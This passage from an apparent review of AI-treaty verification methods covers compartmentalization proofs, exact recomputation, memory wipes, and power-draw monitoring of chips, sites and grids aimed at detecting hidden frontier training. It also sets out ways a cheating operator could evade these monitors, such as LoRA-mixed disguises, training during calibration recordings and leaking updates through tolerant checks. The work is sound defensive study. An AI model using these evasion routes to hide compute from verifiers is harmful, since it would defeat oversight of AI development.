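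No wipe can cover all of a machine's memory. The machine needs an operating system, drivers and working space to run the test, and some chips store keys that the wipe must not overwrite. In an early trial on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, Amodo's engineers overwrote more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB. They think a minimal version of Linux could leave less than 1 GiB unwiped, but they still have to reduce the space taken by GPU drivers. At one byte per parameter, even 1 GiB could hold a model with a billion parameters. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet found a way to wipe it.

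### Tasks too small to contain a training run

Bandwidth limits and memory wipes restrict training without examining what the chips compute. Recomputation checks the computation itself, but when the prover owns the server, the verifier can't tell a chatbot's answer from a training step. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) proposes a test that works without reading the program.

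They call a workload compartmentalized if its traffic divides into separate tasks that each stay within limits on input size, output size, and the computation that turns the input into the output. Each task starts from the same program and weights, which the prover has committed to in advance. Nothing else may pass from one task to the next.

All three limits are necessary. Without a limit on computation, a single task could train a model on data stored alongside the committed program. Without a limit on inputs, one task could continue where another stopped. Without a limit on outputs, a task could send out a finished model.

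Inference fits easily within such limits. A prompt of a million tokens, longer than most customers send, takes up about 2 MB. Training on a trillion tokens, a small fraction of what frontier developers use, takes 2 TB of text and about a million times as much computation as answering the long prompt, so it can't fit into one task.

Even if a cheat divided the training into steps as small as an ordinary request, each step would need the weights and optimizer state that the last one produced. For a large open model such as Kimi K3, these total roughly 10 to 20 TB, which is five to ten million times the size of the long prompt. A compressed update of the Covenant kind, at 27 GB, would still be almost 14,000 times too large. This is why Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre couldn't pass their tests during a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed for the purpose.

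The prover might ignore the limits and hope that random checks miss the false tasks. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs that produces 400 million tokens a second would output 69 TB a day at two bytes per token. One 27 GB update disguised as answers would make up 0.04% of that. If the verifier recomputes 3,200 samples a day, chosen in proportion to their length, it has a 72% chance of sampling part of that update. A training run of 10,000 steps needs more than 300 such updates from every rack, so the prover would almost certainly be caught.

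That calculation holds only if the verifier's recomputation is exact. If the verifier tolerates rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre of this size could leak up to 40 million bits a second, or 432 GB a day. That is enough for 16 compressed updates a day, all of which would pass the checks. With exact recomputation, they estimate a leak of 100 bits a second, and a single update would take about 69 years.

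The argument also depends on how often the prover may change the committed weights. If the prover could commit to a new model every day, it could train elsewhere and use the monitored chips for everything else. Plan A would therefore allow only weights from an approved list, but this restriction is hard to enforce on the prover's own server.

### Reinforcement learning is mostly inference

All these methods assume that training looks different from inference. That is true of pre-training, but in reinforcement learning much of the compute goes to inference, in which the model attempts a task many times. A program then scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results.

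A developer could therefore let its declared chips generate attempts while a small hidden data centre does the learning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a developer that hides 5% of its chips. This is plausible, since past intelligence estimates of hidden military equipment had a median error of about 15%. Most attempts teach a model very little, so the hidden site needs only the best few percent of them, which makes the limits on traffic matter much less. The article concludes that existing prototypes of inference-only verification would hardly slow this kind of training.

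It names three stricter measures and expects any one of them to make such training impractical with current algorithms. None has reached the required level in a test:

| Measure | Required level | State of the art |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wipes | Every few minutes | An estimated 43 minutes for each wipe, without disks |
| Recomputation of outputs | Hidden data below 0.01% of output | Just under 0.5% with tolerant checks; far below 0.01% with exact ones, if Cankaya's estimate holds |
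| Accounting for the chips' work or memory | More than 95% explained by declared inference | No robust demonstration |

Wipes look like the weakest of the three because each one takes a rack 43 minutes, which is too long to repeat every few minutes. Exact recomputation looks the most promising. It needs better software and a secure place to run, but the numbers leave a wide margin.

The article estimates that developers would need at least a year to find algorithms that work under these restrictions, if such algorithms exist. This estimate does not apply when AI systems do the research themselves and progress is very fast. In a later note, the article's author was more optimistic that engineers could develop the measures at short notice, and expected prototypes of some within months.

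The analyses by Sarbakysh and Moskvin and by Lucid Computing leave out reinforcement learning, a large omission given its importance in frontier training.

### Starting with inference

The reasons for checking inference first are largely practical. Inference is easier than training to reproduce exactly and to put a boundary around, and Cankaya would start pilots with it. Lucid Computing likewise presents its traffic limits as a first phase that could be replaced by network taps and recomputation.

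On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against concentrating most technical and political effort on inference-only verification, though she did not call it useless or argue for turning straight to training verification instead. Training verification would check that training follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of operations. She considers this more technically demanding, though it would allow some training to continue.

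The choice of method therefore affects what governments can agree to. Inference-only checks suit a complete pause in training, but they don't help enforce a rule that permits small runs or verify the compute reports that Lifland proposes for companies still training models. If the tools for checking training aren't ready when a pause ends, governments will have to extend the pause or let training resume unchecked.

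In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya expects that checking only the split between training and inference would not be enough to prevent secret AI development. Even chips that run only inference can help a hidden site, because approved models can write code, design experiments and produce training data for it.

Compute outside the monitored data centres is a further difficulty. Plan A would make algorithmic progress public, assuming that every cluster large enough to exploit it is monitored. backslashN (2026) questions that assumption in *backslashN's Shortform*, now that Anthropic has disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models needed. A commenter points out that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. But even 10,000 hidden H100s, or 0.1% of a world total of ten million, could complete a run of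 10^25 operations in about a month.

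## Checking declared work from chip power draw

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can measure the chip's activity without reading its memory or relying on the prover's software. Baker and colleagues included these analog sensors as one of their six layers of verification. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests whether such a sensor can confirm that a GPU is doing only its declared work. Kimpson found no earlier experiment on this question.

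### Why current reveals activity

A chip contains billions of transistors, and switching them takes energy. The power this uses is

P = α × C × V² × f

C is the chip's total electrical capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock speed, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in each clock cycle. Different operations switch different circuits, so the current changes with the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements of 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an A100, depending mostly on the number format.

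When a model processes a prompt, it handles many tokens at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. When it generates an answer one token at a time, those circuits are often idle while weights load from memory. Training adds a backward pass and a weight update. The update moves a lot of data but involves little arithmetic, so the chip's current draw briefly drops.

Cryptographers first studied power traces as a threat. In the late 1990s, Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed that a smart card's power use could reveal its secret key. Power use is a side channel, a physical by-product of a computation that carries information about it.

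### Recognising training

Software can learn to recognize training from these traces. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a Rogowski coil, which senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of an H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces at ten million samples a second, covering 17 open models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. At 38,000 samples a second, it still reached 95%. All the inference recordings were of prompt processing, so the classifier was not tested on token generation.

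Gargiulo and Kulp also tested disguised training, each time with a classifier that had not been trained on that disguise. It detected at least 99% of training disguised by breaking up the weight updates, slowing the chip or mixing in inference. It detected only 48–88% when they combined inference with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A second test, based on the dip in current during a weight update, raised this to at least 98%. In the four models for which they report slowdowns, the disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%.

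In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy, using only the power, temperature and memory readings that Nvidia's chips already provide. They took one reading a second on nine GPU models. About 3% of the non-training samples triggered a false alarm, and the detection rate for disguised training fell to 43% on the hardest disguise that the detector had not seen before. These readings pass through software that the prover controls, so the chip would need new security features to stop the prover from replaying old readings.

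### Matching the declared work

Scher and Thiergart proposed checking instead whether a trace matches the declared work. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, watch the operator run its usual approved workloads and record the chips' physical signals. They would need to see the code again only if later signals stopped matching the recordings. The prover would then have to make hidden training look like a particular declared job, which is harder than making it look unlike training. The verifier would not need examples of cheating to build the test.

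Kimpson tried this on an H200 NVL that Amodo had fitted with a Rogowski coil, taking about 200,000 samples a second. The 23.4 hours of recordings include training, prompt processing and token generation by a language model with 168 million parameters, as well as idle time and non-AI work. Software divided the recordings into five-second windows and computed 25 numbers describing the frequencies and rhythm of each.

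A one-class model learns from examples of a single category, in this case declared work. Kimpson used an isolation forest, a set of 500 decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the windows at a random cut-off on one of the 25 numbers. Unusual windows end up alone after fewer cuts. Suppose one number is between 10 and 11 in every window except one, where it is 50. A random cut between 10 and 50 has a 97.5% chance of isolating the unusual window immediately. The model turns the average number of cuts into a score, which is higher for more unusual windows.

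Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of token generation and idle time. In those recordings, 95% of windows scored below 0.629, so the monitor flags any window above that score. It checks a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The alarm ends after five consecutive windows below the threshold.

### Detection results

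Kimpson tested five disguises: alternating training with inference, running both at once, changing the timing of training steps, adding padding, and lowering the chip's power limit. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows for each disguise, although the data used to build it included no examples of training.

These figures come from recordings that Kimpson also used during development. A separate test day included 188 episodes of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden among token generation. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds. An alarm was already active when 47 of the episodes began, so those detections are weaker evidence.

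On the same day, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the margin between declared work and hidden training was thin. The hidden run that most resembled declared work never scored below 0.658, and resampling the calibration recordings moved the threshold as high as 0.641. Kimpson did not adapt the disguises to the detector or include the LoRA disguise that caused the most trouble in the earlier studies.

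### False alarms in a large cluster

One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day, so a cluster of 10,000 chips would raise about 27,000 a day. If ten chips were secretly used for training and each set off one alarm that day, only about one alarm in 2,700 would be real.

Even this estimate is uncertain because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm occurred. It generated tokens for only 28.5 minutes. No alarms occurred in that time, but that is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour, or 1.5 million a day for the cluster.

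A verifier looking for large training runs could ignore isolated alarms. At 27,000 false alarms a day, the cluster would average 19 a minute, so alarms from 1,000 chips within a few seconds would stand out. But this works only if false alarms on different chips are mostly independent. A software update, for example, could change the power traces of thousands of chips at once. Kimpson tested only one chip, so the experiment can't show how often false alarms would coincide.

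### Faulty reference recordings

The declared-work test depends on its reference, which consists of the recordings that teach the model and those that set the threshold. Kimpson changed both parts to see how the monitor would fail:

| Work used to teach the model | Work used to set the threshold | Hidden training | Declared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation, prompt processing, idle time | Token generation, idle time | Detected all 188 episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours |
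| Token generation | Token generation | Alarm already active at the start of 164 episodes | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
| Token generation | Token generation, idle time | Missed all 188 episodes | No alarms |

The second case is a nuisance, but the verifier would notice it. The third is more dangerous because the monitor misses training without raising any alarms. A model that has learned only token generation gives idle time high anomaly scores, so including idle time in the calibration raises the threshold above the scores for training.

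A prover could cause the same failure deliberately by training during the reference recording. Adding a minute and a half of training to about 28 minutes of calibration recordings was enough to make the monitor miss a training run that shared the chip with inference. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so testing it with an ordinary training job would not have revealed the problem. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recordings and later test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work. But Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may find it hard to be sure that the code they are shown is the code that is running.

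Changes in honest work can also cause false alarms. Kimpson's short reference from one session flagged 29% of token generation on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Recording several sessions helped, and token generation remained recognisable over five days, but the experiment did not test new models or software updates. A real service might run many models and change them often, and each change could require another recording.

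An alarm also doesn't indicate intent. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the reference, the model flagged all prompt processing. The monitor was also in alarm for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares such alarms to anomalies in nuclear inspections, which lead to an inquiry but don't by themselves establish a violation.

### How much hidden work a power reading can rule out

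A verifier could also use power meters to check coverage, but Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's rate of computation has no simple relationship to its power use. Kimpson and colleagues used their A100 measurements to calculate how much hidden work could go undetected because of this uncertainty.

A declared 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. If the verifier must allow for 2.19 picojoules and the prover uses only 1.10, the remaining 1.09 can power two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power leaves room for more hidden operations.

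The hidden work must also fit into the chip's spare time. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity and leaves 58% of its time free. The A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden operations could equal 2 × 0.58 = 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity. A real prover may not be able to reach this upper bound. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

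Recomputing the declared work to find how much energy it needs would reduce the upper bound on hidden work to 34%, but only if the verifier also knew the chip's clock speed. No method for checking clock speed is ready to use, and without knowing the speed, the bound stays near 100%. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power lower the bound to 5.9%, but the verifier would have to justify them. Power readings are therefore much better for detecting a change than for proving that the declared jobs account for all the work.

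### Meters for racks and whole sites

A sensor on every chip would be expensive to install and guard. Baker and colleagues note that measuring individual chips precisely might require changes to the server design, while a few standard meters could measure a whole data centre. Those meters can't measure each chip separately, but in a large training run the chips' power use rises and falls together. Thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, often about once a second.

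*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the rhythm of training in a data centre's power draw, even as that rhythm speeds up or slows down. In simulated five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs only two power readings a second. One meter for the whole site would raise about three false alarms a day, far fewer than 10,000 separate chip monitors would, although both figures depend on untested assumptions about real data centres.

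Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid more than a quarter of the five-minute recordings from the detector, and its strongest form hid 73%. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small training experiment, this disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result.

The study's main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site. Legitimate work can also have a regular rhythm, for example when servers process large batches of prompts. Batteries or other equipment that smooths a data centre's power use could hide the rhythm from a site meter, and operators may install it simply to protect the grid. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

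### Protecting the sensors

Kimpson assumed that the prover couldn't touch the sensor. In a real data centre, the verifier would have to stop the prover from moving it, feeding it a false signal or powering the chip through another cable. Even in the experiment, the sensor missed the current that the GPU drew through its circuit-board slot. Baker and colleagues suggest putting power meters in tamper-evident packaging and monitoring them with video cameras.

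The prover also needs protection, because a fast sensor could expose the secrets that verification is meant to keep. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used side channels to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Baker and colleagues propose that the prover inspect the equipment and that the verifier examine it only on site, under supervision. Analysing the traces there and releasing only the alarms would limit what the verifier learns.

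### Searching the grid for undeclared chips

Power measurements can also help find chips outside declared data centres. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) considers a training run spread over many small sites. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration, uses about 26 kW with cooling, as much as about 20 American homes. A run of 10^27 operations would need about 20,000 H100s for two years. That is at least 1,250 such clusters, and finding one could expose the run.

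Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average. Training also runs day and night, unlike most businesses. Only six of 796 sampled buildings that averaged more than 50 kW had a similarly steady load. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro has found hidden loads of this size by comparing the power entering parts of its network with customers' meter readings, which helped it locate cannabis farms that were stealing electricity. By Parshall's estimate there were about 4,000 farms at the peak, each using 20–40 kW, and the utility eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

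A cluster behind the meter of a much larger business is harder to find. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios inspectors would need to make around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as US workplace safety inspectors make. Large sites can also be hard to identify from power use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that a utility would notice a steady 10 MW load but couldn't tell from its size whether the customer was running AI chips. Grid monitoring also requires the utility's cooperation, which a verifier may not get in a rival state, and operators can avoid being monitored by generating their own electricity.
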